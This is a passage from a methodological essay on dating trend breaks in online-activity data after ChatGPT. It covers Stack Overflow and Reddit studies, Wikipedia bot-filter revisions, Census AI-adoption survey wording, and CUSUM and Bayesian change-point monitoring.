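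Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, provide a better check on this explanation. They took the 50 most popular topics on Stack Overflow and compared the change in questions around ChatGPT's release with the change over the same months a year earlier. Questions fell markedly. They found no decline in Reddit communities where programmers discuss the same topics, although a slump in the industry should have reduced posting there as well. They also estimate that visits to Stack Overflow fell by about 12%, but traffic figures can shift when the counting method changes, which the next section examines.

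The standard errors are a weaker part of the comparison between sites. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues calculate them as if each month provided independent evidence, which doesn't allow for a slow drift peculiar to one site. With one affected site and four others, there are too few sites to estimate how often such drifts occur. A survey of about 89,000 developers also gives only modest support. Those who used ChatGPT were 0.8 percentage points (2.7% in relative terms) less likely to contribute to Stack Overflow every week than similar developers who didn't. But Stack Overflow recruited respondents largely through its own site, so people who had left it for a chatbot were unlikely to take part.

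The two studies differ on who left. Burtch and colleagues found that the average age of the accounts used to ask questions rose after ChatGPT's release, which suggests that newcomers left first. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that posts from first-time posters fell by only 8% relative to the comparison sites, while posts from people with 1 to 100 earlier posts fell by more than a fifth. Different definitions of a newcomer may explain part of this, since someone can own an account for years before posting.

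### The decline after three years

*The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) follows Stack Overflow for much longer, using 2.27 million questions about 30 programming languages posted between November 2020 and November 2025. It fits an interrupted time series with the break fixed at ChatGPT's release. Three years after the release, the number of questions was about 80% below the pre-release trend, and it had fallen in all 30 languages.

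This design has no comparison sites and extends a two-year trend for three more years. But the most obvious error would make the estimate too small. If questions were still falling from their pandemic peak in 2021 and 2022, the extended line slopes down too steeply, and the real gap is larger than 80%. Ordinary noise is too small to explain the gap. Even if weekly counts varied around the trend by 10%, with an autocorrelation of 0.6, the standard error of the extended line after three years would be only about 14%.

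It is harder to say how much of this fall AI caused. The decline may reinforce itself, because people have less reason to ask on a site where fewer people answer. The data also cover the period of the moderators' strike, but that ended in August 2023 and the decline continued for more than two years afterwards.

The kinds of question that disappeared also suggest that AI contributed to the decline. Han and colleagues used a language model to sort 54,600 questions about Python by difficulty, and checked its ratings against questions whose difficulty four people had agreed on. The share of basic questions fell from 33% before ChatGPT's release to about 7% three years later, while the share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%.

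These figures are shares, and the number of advanced questions probably fell too. If Python questions were 80% below their earlier trend, as questions across all the languages were, then advanced questions were about 28% below trend and basic ones about 96% below. A general loss of interest in the site wouldn't obviously produce this difference, although moderators could have contributed by closing basic questions more strictly. Han and colleagues' other measure of difficulty, the complexity of the code in each question, gives weaker support. Its test statistic of 4.1 is significant for a date fixed in advance, but would not be if they had searched for the date.

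Both teams also tested whether the fall grew with exposure to AI. Han and colleagues found larger declines in languages with more earlier questions that a model could have learned from. Across 69 topics, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that posts also declined more for languages used in more projects on the code-sharing site GitHub (a correlation of −0.45).

That correlation may be partly due to the units. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues measured each topic's change in standard deviations of its weekly count, and small counts vary more in proportion to their size. If chance alone caused the variation, the standard deviation would be 1% of the weekly count for a topic with 10,000 posts a week and 10% for one with 100. A 20% fall would then be 20 standard deviations for the first topic and 2 for the second. The researchers report that a separate comparison of more and less popular languages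 agreed with the correlation, but percentage changes for each language would be a clearer test.

### A break one month before ChatGPT

All of these studies fixed the date in advance, but Zou, Cai and Ma (2026), in *Voronoi-Elitism Genetic Algorithm*, estimated it from the data. They introduce a search method that starts with many random sets of break dates, keeps the sets that fit best, and combines and alters them to produce new ones. They tried it on daily activity from a Stack Exchange site between February 2018 and July 2023. They don't name the site, but their reference to "mathematical engagement" suggests it is a mathematics site.

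The Bayesian information criterion selected four segments, each with its own level and slope. The breaks in the number of questions fell in December 2019, May 2020 and October 2022. Zou and colleagues associate the first two with the pandemic and the third with ChatGPT, which came out the following month.

ChatGPT could not have caused the break if the October 2022 date is exact, but the date could be off by months. In the same results, the number of answers breaks in late March 2020, as lockdowns began, while the number of questions breaks in December 2019. If the pandemic caused both breaks, the method dated one of them about three months too early. An error of that size in either direction would put the October 2022 break anywhere from July 2022 to January 2023. That range includes ChatGPT's release, but also rapid rises in interest rates and the start of a university year.

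Seasonality is a serious concern for a mathematics site because students ask more questions during term. The last segment runs from October, near the start of the autumn term, to July, in the summer holiday. With this seasonal pattern, activity would fall over those months in any year, and Zou and colleagues describe no seasonal adjustment. Their data end before a second autumn could show whether activity recovered.

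Zou and colleagues describe the slopes after October 2022 as significantly negative, with narrow confidence intervals, but the 95% intervals for all nine slopes after the first segments (three each for questions, answers and accepted answers) include zero. For questions in the last segment, the estimate is −11, with an interval from −26 to +31. The intervals are probably this wide because the break dates shifted when they repeated the search on reshuffled data. The reshuffling also removed any autocorrelation, so the true uncertainty is probably even greater.

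All three measures of activity break in October 2022, but this is weaker evidence than breaks in three independent series would be, because a site with fewer questions will also have fewer answers and accepted answers.

The October date doesn't weaken the evidence that ChatGPT reduced activity on Stack Overflow, because that evidence comes from a comparison with mathematics sites. The comparison understates the fall on Stack Overflow if ChatGPT also reduced activity on the mathematics sites, and it removes at least part of the effect of any other shock that reduced activity on both.

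### Advice communities on Reddit

Stack Overflow is an unusual site, with strict rules about what people may ask. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, looked for a similar fall in Reddit communities where people seek practical help. Before calculating any outcomes, they sorted the communities into four groups:

- 26 informational communities, such as those for legal advice and technical support, where a chatbot could supply the answer.
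- 29 support communities, such as those for grief, where people want a reply from a person.
- 6 curiosity communities, such as "explain like I'm five", where people ask mostly for fun.
- 90 hobby communities, such as those for knitting and houseplants, where people mostly share projects and talk. These were the controls.

The researchers compared posts from December 2021 to May 2022 with posts from December 2022 to May 2023. Using the same calendar months removes seasonal differences, and comparing against hobby communities accounts for anything that affected Reddit as a whole. For example, if monthly posts rise from 1,000 to 1,100 in an informational community and from 1,000 to 1,050 in a hobby community, the informational community has a relative rise of 4.8% (1.10/1.05 ≈ 1.048).

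Posts in informational communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby communities. On the regression's logarithmic scale, the estimate is +0.050, with a standard error of 0.043 and a 95% interval from −0.034 to +0.135. The lower end corresponds to a fall of 3.4%. The estimate stayed between +0.035 and +0.071 when any one informational community was left out.

### Excluding a fall smaller than the design could reliably detect

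Ibrahim and Zaki calculated beforehand that the smallest fall they could reliably detect was about 14%. Their data can still exclude any fall larger than 3.4%, because that limit comes from the observed results, while the 14% was the study's expected sensitivity.

The smallest detectable change describes the study design before the results are known. At 80% power, it is about 2.8 standard errors. The standard error was 0.043, slightly smaller than planned, so the smallest detectable change corresponds to a fall of about 11%.

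The confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate. The data exclude falls larger than 3.4% partly because the estimate was positive, more than one standard error above zero. If the estimate had been exactly zero, the same design would have excluded only falls larger than about 8%. Another study of the same size might therefore not exclude falls as small as this one did.

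The limit also depends on the standard error, which Ibrahim and Zaki could check against placebo dates. They repeated the whole comparison at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed. For the informational communities, the average result was −0.004, so the design has almost no bias. But the results ranged from −0.133 (a fall of more than 12%) to +0.093, with a standard deviation of 0.062, even though ChatGPT could not have caused any of them.

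If 0.062 is a better guide to the uncertainty than 0.043, the data rule out only declines of more than about 7%. Ibrahim and Zaki warn against using 0.062 this way, because neighbouring placebo dates share most of their months. Across the five dates that overlap least, the standard deviation is 0.052, which would put the limit at about 5%. Both limits rule out a decline on the scale of Stack Overflow's and, by a smaller margin, the 8.3% decline that an earlier study by Gao and Hahn reported for 17 Reddit advice communities.

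### A decline that began long before ChatGPT

The curiosity communities show most clearly why the placebo dates matter. Their posts fell by 18.3% relative to the hobby communities, with a p-value of 0.002. A chatbot can answer exactly the kind of question that people ask there, so a researcher without placebo dates could easily have reported this as an effect of ChatGPT. But the average result at the placebo dates was almost identical:

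| Type of community | Change after ChatGPT | Average at placebo dates | Range at placebo dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informational | +5.1% | −0.4% | −12.5% to +9.7% |
| Support | −1.8% | +11.0% | −17.1% to +27.4% |
| Curiosity | −18.3% | −17.9% | −24.8% to −10.2% |

Curiosity communities had been losing about 18% of their posts a year, relative to hobby communities, for at least five years. The estimates showed a relative fall at all 66 placebo dates. Comparing one year with the next will show such a decline at any date, whether or not anything happened then.

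ChatGPT may still have affected the curiosity communities despite this match. Ibrahim and Zaki calculate that the design could detect a change only if the decline steepened from about 18% a year to about 25%. The older decline might also have been about to slow, in which case ChatGPT could have kept it going.

Posts in the support communities barely changed after ChatGPT's release, but they had been growing about 11% a year relative to posts in the hobby communities. Subtracting that earlier trend, as one would for the curiosity communities, gives a fall of about 11%. The placebo results for this group vary so much that the fall could easily be chance. Still, Ibrahim and Zaki's statement that every estimate matches its earlier trend fits this group less well than the other two.

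### Could drift explain why published studies disagree?

Ibrahim and Zaki argue that this kind of drift could explain why earlier studies got conflicting results. In a typical year without any event, support and curiosity communities moved apart by about 0.3 log points, which is more than most of the published effects. This is a strong reason to distrust comparisons between different types of community, but it is less convincing as an explanation of the particular studies Ibrahim and Zaki list.

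Some of the disagreement comes from comparing different quantities. Ibrahim and Zaki contrast the 25% fall found by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues with the 14% fall that Xue and colleagues found on the same site, but the first is the gap at the end of the period and the second is an average. The two studies' averages are almost the same, at 15% and 14%. An earlier version of Xue and colleagues' study gave only 2.6%, which remains hard to reconcile with the others. Other differences are between platforms. Burtch and colleagues found a fall on Stack Overflow and none on Reddit, which agrees with Ibrahim and Zaki's result.

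Drift does not bias every design. Ibrahim and Zaki object that Burtch and colleagues' comparison with the previous year leaves long-running trends uncontrolled, but the comparison does remove a steady trend. If questions fall by 1% a month in both years, the percentage change from autumn to winter is the same in each, and subtracting one from the other leaves zero. A trend would produce a false effect only if it changed between the two years, which could happen as a pandemic surge fades.

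The fall on Stack Overflow is also probably too large and sudden to be ordinary drift. From 2016 to 2022, weekly posts declined by about 10% a year. They then fell by a third in six months, and the number of questions was 80% below trend after three years. Ibrahim and Zaki ran no placebo dates on Stack Overflow, so their results can't show how often such a fall occurs there without a cause. They suggest that the platforms may really differ, because someone whose question might break Stack Overflow's strict rules can take it to a chatbot instead.

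Repeating each published method at placebo dates on its original data would be more informative. Researchers could compare Stack Overflow with the same four sites at every earlier date the records allow, and check whether a 25% gap ever opened within six months.

### Reddit after the first six months

The main Reddit comparison ends in May 2023, when far fewer people used chatbots than now, so Ibrahim and Zaki also compared 2021–22 with 2024–25. Posts in informational communities were 24% higher relative to hobby communities, or about 13% after subtracting the drift measured at a placebo date. The data allowed only one placebo date for a comparison this long.

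They don't attribute this rise to ChatGPT, because other events affected the same months. Google signed a licensing deal with Reddit in February 2024 and introduced AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above search results, in May 2024. More prominent links in search results could send more people to Reddit, but the summaries could remove their reason to visit.

A platform's rules can also create a bend. From June to August 2023, many communities restricted posting to protest Reddit's new charges for access to its data. The gap between informational and hobby communities jumped to about 40% above its earlier level, then fell back. A search for a single break over the whole period might well place the break at that protest or at the rise in early 2024, and neither date would show when people began asking chatbots for advice.

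### Whether AI-written posts hid a human decline

The number of posts could hold steady even as people posted less, if AI-written posts made up the difference. Ibrahim and Zaki calculated how many AI-written posts that would take. An 8.3% fall is −0.087 on the logarithmic scale, while the lower end of their interval is −0.034. To account for the difference between those two figures, AI would need to have written about 5.1% of the posts in informational communities, beyond its share in hobby communities.

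Ibrahim and Zaki then scored 274,411 posts from 2021–22 and 2024–25 with Fast-DetectGPT, a program that measures how closely a text's word choices match those a language model would predict. Such programs are often wrong about individual texts, so they used only each community's average score. Subtracting the earlier average from the later one removes any bias that stays the same over time.

To convert scores into shares of posts, the researchers gave four language models the titles of 300 real posts from before ChatGPT and had them write new posts for those titles. The new posts scored 1.56 to 2.48 points higher than human posts, depending on the model. The average score in informational communities rose by 0.053 relative to hobby communities. Dividing that rise by the score gaps gives an extra AI-written share of between 2.1% (using 2.48) and 3.4% (using 1.56).

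Both figures are only slightly below 5.1%, and the 95% interval excludes 5.1% for only one of the four models. Scores fell in every group between the two periods. The relative rise appears only because they fell furthest in hobby communities, so something other than AI was also changing how people wrote. The program can't score posts shorter than 200 characters, and it may miss posts that people wrote with AI and then edited.

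The threshold also depends on the narrow interval. With the wider limits that the placebo dates suggest, an extra AI-written share of between 1.5% and 3.4% would be enough to hide an 8.3% fall, and the four estimates lie in that range. But they describe 2024–25, and the share was probably lower in early 2023, the period of the main comparison. A human decline as large as Stack Overflow's would be much harder to hide.

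Ibrahim and Zaki found no sign that AI-written replies had increased more in informational communities than in hobby communities. This result doesn't cover DeepSeek-V3 or GLM-5.2, because neither of their two detection programs could reliably recognise comments written by those models. Following individual accounts would show more directly whether the people who used to ask questions still do. They chose not to collect account histories because their sample includes communities for bereaved people and survivors of abuse, and the histories might identify members.

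## Breaks made by a change in counting: Wikipedia and other series

Machine activity counted as human can hide a decline in human activity, and it can also cause a sudden fall in the figures when someone learns to detect it. Wikipedia's readership statistics have both problems. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, sorts page views into three classes. "Spider" views come from programs that identify themselves, "automated" views come from suspected bots that don't, and "user" views, which serve as the measure of human readership, are everything else.

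### The 2025 revision of Wikipedia's readership

In May 2025, user views were 9% higher than a year earlier. Wikimedia Phabricator's *NEW BUG REPORT* (2025), an entry in the Foundation's public bug tracker, traces most of the rise to Brazil, where monthly views had risen from 275 million to 1.5 billion. Most of this traffic had no referrer (the record of which page a visitor came from). Volunteers had also noticed oddities, and one asked on the tracker how the talk page of a long-gone user could get 10,000 views.

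The old filter labelled visitors as human if they had viewed fewer than 10 pages, before checking how fast they viewed them. Bots that sent short bursts of requests under many identities therefore got through. The engineers wrote a new rule to find groups of internet addresses that requested the same "diff" pages, which compare two versions of an article. Crawlers request these pages in bulk because they follow every link they find.

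The Foundation applied the new rule to its data for March to August 2025 and found that much of the surge in May and June came from bots built to evade detection. It explained the revision in October 2025 in *New User Trends on Wikipedia*, which it also published in Arabic as *اتجاهات جديدة في استخدام ويكيبيديا* (2026). Human views in the revised series were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024. The Foundation attributes the fall to generative AI and social media.

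### Opposite breaks in the same spring

Suppose the year-on-year change in human views had averaged zero for two years, with independent monthly noise of 3 percentage points. In the unrevised data, two months at +9% would give a test statistic of about 17, well above the search threshold of 8.68. In the revised data, six months at −8% would give about 34. The first search would report an upward break in May 2025, and the second a downward break in March 2025. (The usual trimming would have excluded the upward break because it was only two months old, which here would have prevented a false alarm.)

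March 2025 is also the first month under the new rule. The Foundation normally deletes its raw logs after 90 days, and its engineers got an extension in June, which probably explains why the revision doesn't go back further. The 2024 figures in the 8% comparison were therefore still counted under the old rule.

The new rule may also lower the count on ordinary days. An early version removed 3–4% of user traffic on a normal day in April 2025 and about 85% on a peak day in May. If the final version also removed 3–4% on ordinary days, and would have removed the same share in 2024, the like-for-like fall was only about 4–5%. With the noise assumed above, a 3.5% drop caused entirely by the rule would give a statistic of 6.5, which is high enough to detect a break at a date fixed in advance but too low when searching for the date.

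The adjustment is uncertain. The 85% can't describe all of Wikimedia's traffic, which had risen by only 9%. The engineers probably ran their test on a smaller set, so the 3–4% may not apply worldwide. They also worked on reducing false positives before they introduced the rule. But any bots that still escaped detection in 2025 would make the true fall larger than 8%.

### Later figures

*Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop* (2026), Tarkowski and Valdelli's white paper for the Swiss Wikimedia association, reports that human views fell by a further 11.7% on average in the first five months of 2026. From March onward, both years being compared come after the 2025 revision, so this drop is better evidence of a real decline than the original 8%.

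The two years are still not fully comparable. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Inflated user traffic since November 2025* (2025) describes another wave of disguised bots, this time mainly from Vietnam, Hong Kong and the Philippines, which was still inflating the count in January 2026. If those views remain in the data, the decline is larger than 11.7%. If the Foundation has since removed them with a stricter filter, the two years were again counted under different rules. In *The New Era of Wikimedia Traffic* (2026), the Foundation concludes that human readership is falling, but that changes in bot identification make it hard to determine exactly how much.

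Tarkowski and Valdelli also report that May 2026 had 12.4 billion human views, the lowest monthly figure since the records began in 2015. But the Foundation began separating suspected bots from human readers only in April 2020, so the earlier figures include bots that it would now exclude.

The same problem may affect *Wikipedia's traffic drop* (Villa, 2026), which found that views of important articles in eight languages were 26% lower in the year to March 2026 than in 2016–2019. If 5% of the earlier views came from bots that the Foundation would now remove, the human decline would be about 22%. A uniform counting change can't explain the pattern across topics, since views of mathematics, physical sciences and technology articles fell by 43% to 85% while views of geography articles held up well. However, the bot wave of late 2025 filled the most-viewed lists of many small Wikipedias with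 geography articles. If the bots also visited the larger editions, they could have hidden part of a decline in geography views.

### A new question about firms' use of AI

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey originally asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". The share answering yes rose from 4.6% in early 2024 to 10% in September 2025, according to the Economic Innovation Group (EIG). In November the Bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, including tasks such as marketing and bookkeeping, and the share was 17.3%. By the end of the year it was about 18%.

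Allen (2026) calculates in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that the old measure grew by 68%, or about 4 percentage points, in the year to September. At that pace it would have reached roughly 10.7% in November. A break test on the joined series would therefore find a jump of about 6.6 points, more than a year and a half of growth at the earlier pace. Bai's formula would date such a large jump very precisely, but the date would mark the switch to the new questionnaire.

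The later figures show no continuing surge. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share of firms using AI between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. Changing the weights could have produced an even larger break than changing the wording did. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) finds that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees.

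### The Stack Overflow traffic chart

In 2023, a chart circulated on social media that seemed to show Stack Overflow's traffic collapsing, and some readers inferred a fall of 35% or 50%. Stack Overflow replied in *Insights into Stack Overflow's traffic* that the chart used deprecated data. In May 2022, the company had reclassified the cookie that Google Analytics used to count visitors, so Google Analytics recorded fewer of them. In September 2022, the company moved to a new version of Google Analytics but left the old chart on a page that experienced users could see.

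Someone who compared average visitor counts before and after November 2022 would have attributed the missing visitors to ChatGPT. Searching for the break date might have prevented this mistake, because a sharp loss of recorded visitors in May 2022 would have produced a break six months before ChatGPT's release.

The company said that traffic in 2023 was about 5% lower than in 2022 on average, and about 14% lower in April, which it linked to developers trying GPT-4. It did not explain how it had made the two years comparable, although both counting changes happened during 2022. It had a commercial reason to prefer a small number. A reader replied that the site's database showed questions and answers down by more than 70% from their peak in May 2020. Those counts don't depend on cookies, but they don't measure traffic. Someone who reads an old answer adds to the traffic without posting anything,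 so visits could stay steady while the number of questions fell sharply.

### Measuring both ways during an overlap

The most reliable remedy is to run the old and new methods side by side for a while. If a survey put the old AI question to 5,000 firms and the new one to another 5,000, and the shares were 10% and 17%, an analyst would know the 7-point difference to within about 1.3 points. The analyst could then subtract the difference due to wording and examine what remains.

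Wikimedia Foundation analysts did something similar when the foundation created its "automated" class in April 2020. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Update regular reporting to reflect break-out of "automated" traffic* records their decision to keep the old definition in headline figures for about a year and give the new one alongside it. This kept each year comparable with the last, provided that automated traffic stayed roughly constant. That assumption would fail badly today, since views in the automated class grew from an average of 0.9 billion a month to 4.5 billion in September 2025, according to Tarkowski and Valdelli.

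Analysts also have to plan an overlap before the old method ends. They can sometimes apply a new rule to old web logs, but only if someone has kept the logs. With a survey, they can't later collect the answers firms would have given to a new question in 2024.

### Splicing with an estimated offset

Without an overlap, an analyst can estimate the difference between the last old figure and the first new one, then adjust the older data to match. The result depends on whether the adjustment adds or multiplies. Adding 7.3 points to the old Census figures turns the 4.6% of early 2024 into 11.9%, while multiplying them by 1.73 gives 8.0%. Adoption from early 2024 to November 2025 therefore grew by 45% under the first method and more than doubled under the second.

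Both versions assume that no real change occurred between September and November, so neither can detect a surge in those months, though one may have occurred. Allen also examines a separate survey of individuals, in which about 41% reported using generative AI for work in November 2025, with the fastest growth in the most recent quarter.

A single national offset can also distort comparisons between industries. A builder that uses AI only for invoices counts as a user only under the new question, while a software company that uses it to write its product counts under both. Adding the same number of points to both industries' older figures would leave an apparent jump in construction's adoption when the question changed. Separate offsets for each industry would reduce this error, but each would be less precise because it would be based on a smaller sample.

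### Keeping a log of measurement changes

Analysts should list every known change in definitions, software, coverage and wording before they interpret a break. The page-view table kept by the Wikimedia Foundation's Movement Insights team is a good model. Its notes record the 2020 split, a loss of data between June 2021 and January 2022, and a delay caused by the 2025 correction. The Federal Reserve (2026) also puts a note about the change in the Census question beneath its chart of AI adoption, but anyone who downloads only the numbers will miss it.

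A log can't show for certain what caused a break. The Wikimedia Foundation's changelog dates the "automated" class to 29 April 2020, when lockdowns were also changing how much people read. If a break date is uncertain by a year either way, most breaks in Wikipedia's figures since 2020 will match some entry in the log. A log also omits changes that nobody noticed. The rise in May 2025 began while the filter stayed the same and the bots changed. Direct checks on the data are therefore useful as well, such as Czuma's test of whether hyphens had been turning into em-dashes.

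### Checking a second source

A second source helps most when its counting method is independent of the first source's. For Wikipedia, two sources show traffic moving in opposite directions. The Signpost (2026), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's volunteers, cites estimates from the analytics company Similarweb that visits fell by 23% between 2022 and 2025. In Movement Insights' table, which covers all Wikimedia projects and excludes only self-declared bots, average monthly page views rose by 7% between the year to June 2022 and the year to June 2025. Visits and page views are different quantities, but an increase in disguised bots would also help explain the gap.

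In the same table, total views fell 7% in the final year, from 19.4 to 18.0 billion a month. Moving views from "user" to "automated" can't cause that fall, because the total includes both. But the table can't show how much of the fall was in human reading and how much in bot traffic.

A narrower series can avoid some of the contamination. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) uses visits from search engines and compares English articles with the same articles in other languages. The bots of 2025 mostly arrived without a referrer, so they should have affected this measure much less. According to Southern's *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (2026), the study found that Google's AI summaries reduced search referrals by about 5%. Google disputes the metric.

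Estimates of search's share of Wikipedia's traffic range from 36% to about 80%, so a 5% loss of search referrals would reduce total traffic by roughly 2% to 4%, which would explain only part of an 8% decline. But the study may understate the summaries' effect on people who see them, because Google showed summaries for only some searches and much of English Wikipedia's audience lives outside the United States.

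### Why counts of people and machines keep breaking

Most statistical agencies can keep a definition unchanged for years, but a count that separates people from machines loses accuracy if its method stays the same, because the machines get better at imitating people. In *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, Foundation employees Petrillo and Müller report that bots produce 35% of page views and that some crawlers disguise their identity. Wikimedia's bot filter has to change in response, and each change can create a break in the series.

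Suppose human views start at 100 and fall by one a month, while undetected bot views start at zero and rise by one a month. The measured total stays at 100 for a year. Engineers then improve the filter and remove all the bot views, and the total drops to 88. A break test would date the whole decline to the month of the improvement, although human views had been falling for a year. If human views had stayed at 100, the total would have risen to 112 and then dropped back to 100, producing a downward break even though human views had not fallen.

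Testing placebo dates from before the bots improved would not reveal this error, and a control series that uses the same filter could have a false break in the same month. Demand for AI training data is one reason for the extra crawling, so AI can cause both the change being measured and the errors in measuring it. An analyst therefore cannot treat the counting change as unrelated to AI, although one could do so with Stack Overflow's cookie.

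Extra filters help for a time. Pew Research Center (2026) excluded Wikipedia pages with less than 5% or more than 95% of their views from mobile devices, since such shares suggest bots. A bot that used the mobile and desktop sites in ordinary proportions would pass this test, and one that sent a false referrer would distort the search figures. Programs that detect AI-written text, including those Ibrahim and Zaki used, have the same weakness. For any such indicator, analysts should store the raw records where privacy allows, so that they can apply each new filter to earlier years.

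## Watching an indicator as data arrive, and choosing between a fixed year and an estimated break

The break searches described so far examine existing records. Someone who updates an indicator every month also wants to know whether the latest figures show a change happening now. Each month they have to raise an alarm or keep waiting, and either choice can be wrong.

An analyst who dates a 2022 break in 2026 has several years of figures on each side of it. An alarm raised three months after a change can draw on only three months of evidence, a constraint described in *TWIN* (2025), a paper on monitoring methods. Methods for dating past breaks often compare neighbouring stretches of the series, while monitoring methods usually compare the latest figures with an earlier training period that the analyst assumes was stable. Even an analyst who distrusts fixed reference years therefore needs a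 reference period to run an alarm.

### Why rerunning an ordinary test each month fails

Repeating a break test whenever a new figure arrives makes a false alarm more likely, as the Bank of England paper *Multivariate methods for monitoring structural change* explains. A test at the 5% level has a one in 20 chance of reporting a change that never happened if the analyst runs it once, and that chance grows with repeated testing.

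Suppose an analyst tests every month whether an indicator's average since a fixed date differs from its well-measured earlier average. If nothing has changed and the months are independent, the chance of at least one false positive reaches about 25% after 20 monthly tests. *Monitoring Structural Change* (Chu, White and Stinchcombe, 1996) showed that a false positive is certain if the testing never stops, because random errors eventually push the average more than any fixed number of standard errors from its true value.

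One solution is to accept occasional false alarms and control how often they occur on average. Factories have long set their quality-control charts this way. Chu and colleagues instead limited the probability of ever raising a false alarm, for example to 5%. *Nonparametric sequential change-point detection for multivariate time series* (2020) explains that this guarantee is only approximate and requires a long training period, which few indicators of human influence have.

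The delay also depends on where the calculation starts. The conventional method adds up forecast errors from the start of monitoring, so several years without a change can hide a recent one. *Backward CUSUM for Testing and Monitoring Structural Change* (2020) adds them up backwards from the latest observation and finds that this can detect changes much sooner.

### The cumulative-sum chart

The cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, is a standard factory method that also suits monthly indicators. It adds up small deviations in the same direction until together they are too large to ignore. The analyst takes an average and a standard deviation from the training period, then does the following with each new figure:

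1. Calculate z, the number of standard deviations by which the figure exceeds the training average.
2. Update the upper sum, which looks for increases: new sum = old sum + z − k, or zero if the result is negative.
3. Update the lower sum, which looks for decreases: new sum = old sum − z − k, or zero if the result is negative.
4. Raise an alarm if either sum exceeds the threshold h.

The allowance k is subtracted at each step, so ordinary variation tends to return both sums to zero. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting k to half the shift the analyst most wants to catch. This choice detects that shift fastest on average among charts with the same false-alarm rate. An allowance of 0.5 therefore suits a shift of one standard deviation.

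A textbook chapter, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, works through 15 artificial values with a standard deviation of 5. The true average is 50 for the first seven values and about 56.5 after that. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the upper sum develops as follows:

| Observation | Value | z | Upper sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 52.5 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 59.8 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 59.5 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
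| 10 | 59.3 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 55.7 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 57.2 | 1.43 | 5.91 |

The alarm comes at observation 12, the fifth value after the change. No value is as far as three standard deviations from 50, so a simple chart that reacts only to single extreme values would not have raised an alarm.

The alarm is correct, but the usual method of dating the change puts it six observations too early. Analysts usually assume that a change began just after the sum was last at zero. Here, that puts the start at observation 2, because a chance high value at observation 4 kept the sum above zero. Searching the same 12 values for the best level shift, with at least two values on each side, correctly places the break between observations 7 and 8. An analyst should therefore run a separate search for the date after an alarm.

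### The trade-off between delay and false alarms

For independent, normally distributed data, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the average number of observations before this chart raises an alarm. JMP's *Using ARL (Average Run Length)* adds the average for a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation.

| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Observations until an alarm | With monthly data | With annual data |
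|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 465 | 39 years | 465 years |
| 0.25 | 139 | 12 years | 139 years |
| 0.5 | 38 | 3 years | 38 years |
| 1 | 10.4 | 10 months | 10 years |
| 2 | 4.0 | 4 months | 4 years |

With these settings, a monthly chart would detect a shift of one standard deviation in less than a year, but an annual chart would take a decade, which is too slow for a technology that changes every few months. The annual chart would also give only one false alarm every 465 years, which is far stricter than anyone needs. If the analyst lowers its threshold to 2 and watches only for declines, the average delay falls to between four and five years, with a false alarm about once every four decades.

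Watching many indicators makes false alarms more frequent. With 20 independent monthly indicators, one of the charts would raise a false alarm about every 23 months (465 / 20), and there is a 40% chance of at least one in any year. Raising the threshold from 5 to 8 would reduce this to about one false alarm every 40 years across all 20 charts. The average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation would grow only from 10 months to 16. Each extra point on the threshold multiplies the time between false alarms by almost three but adds only about two months of delay.

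Real indicators are not independent. A recession could set off half the charts in the same month, so several simultaneous alarms may be evidence of only one event.

The table's figures also apply only if the analyst knows the true average and standard deviation. If they estimate the average from 16 independent months, its standard error is a quarter of a standard deviation. An error of that size affects the chart in the same way as a real shift, and would trigger an alarm after 139 months on average even if nothing had changed. Underestimating the standard deviation by 10% would cut the average time between false alarms from 465 months to about 195. Autocorrelation has a larger effect, and even the mild 0.21 that Contaldi measured would cut the 465 months by roughly four-fifths. An analyst should therefore set the threshold by simulating series with the same autocorrelation and length of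 training period as the indicator.

If the indicator already has a trend, the analyst can chart the indicator's distance from that trend. The chart then responds to a change of slope, but only after the distance has grown. If the indicator falls a further tenth of a standard deviation below its trend each month, the lower sum would pass 5 in about the fifteenth month, ignoring noise.

An analyst who suspects that AI has already changed the indicator when they set up the chart can start both sums at half the threshold instead of zero. This cuts the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 observations to 6.4, while the average time to a false alarm falls only from 465 observations to 430.

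### The probability of a recent break

*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) estimates a probability for every possible length of time since the last break. When a new figure arrives, the method calculates how well the figure fits the data since each possible break date. It raises the probability of the dates with a good fit, lowers the others, and sets aside a small probability that a new segment is starting.

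The analyst has to choose that small probability, called the hazard, and it can matter a great deal. Suppose an indicator has been stable for years, and then two consecutive months are both three standard deviations below its average. Before seeing those months, the analyst expected that any new segment's average would differ from the old one by an amount with a standard deviation of three. The method then gives these probabilities of a break within the past two months:

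| Assumed frequency of breaks | After the first low month | After the second |
|---|---|---|
| One every 10 years | 13% | 91% |
| One every 100 years | 1.5% | 50% |

Both rows use the same data. Nobody knows how often to expect AI to break a trend, so an analyst should publish the result for several hazards. Adams and MacKay assumed an average of 250 trading days between breaks for share prices and 1,000 weeks for British coal-mining disasters.

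Their method also assumes that observations within a segment are independent and come from the same distribution. A steadily falling indicator violates this assumption, so the method may split it into short segments with lower and lower averages. The analyst can avoid this by removing the trend first or including one in each segment's model.

### Testing only the latest months

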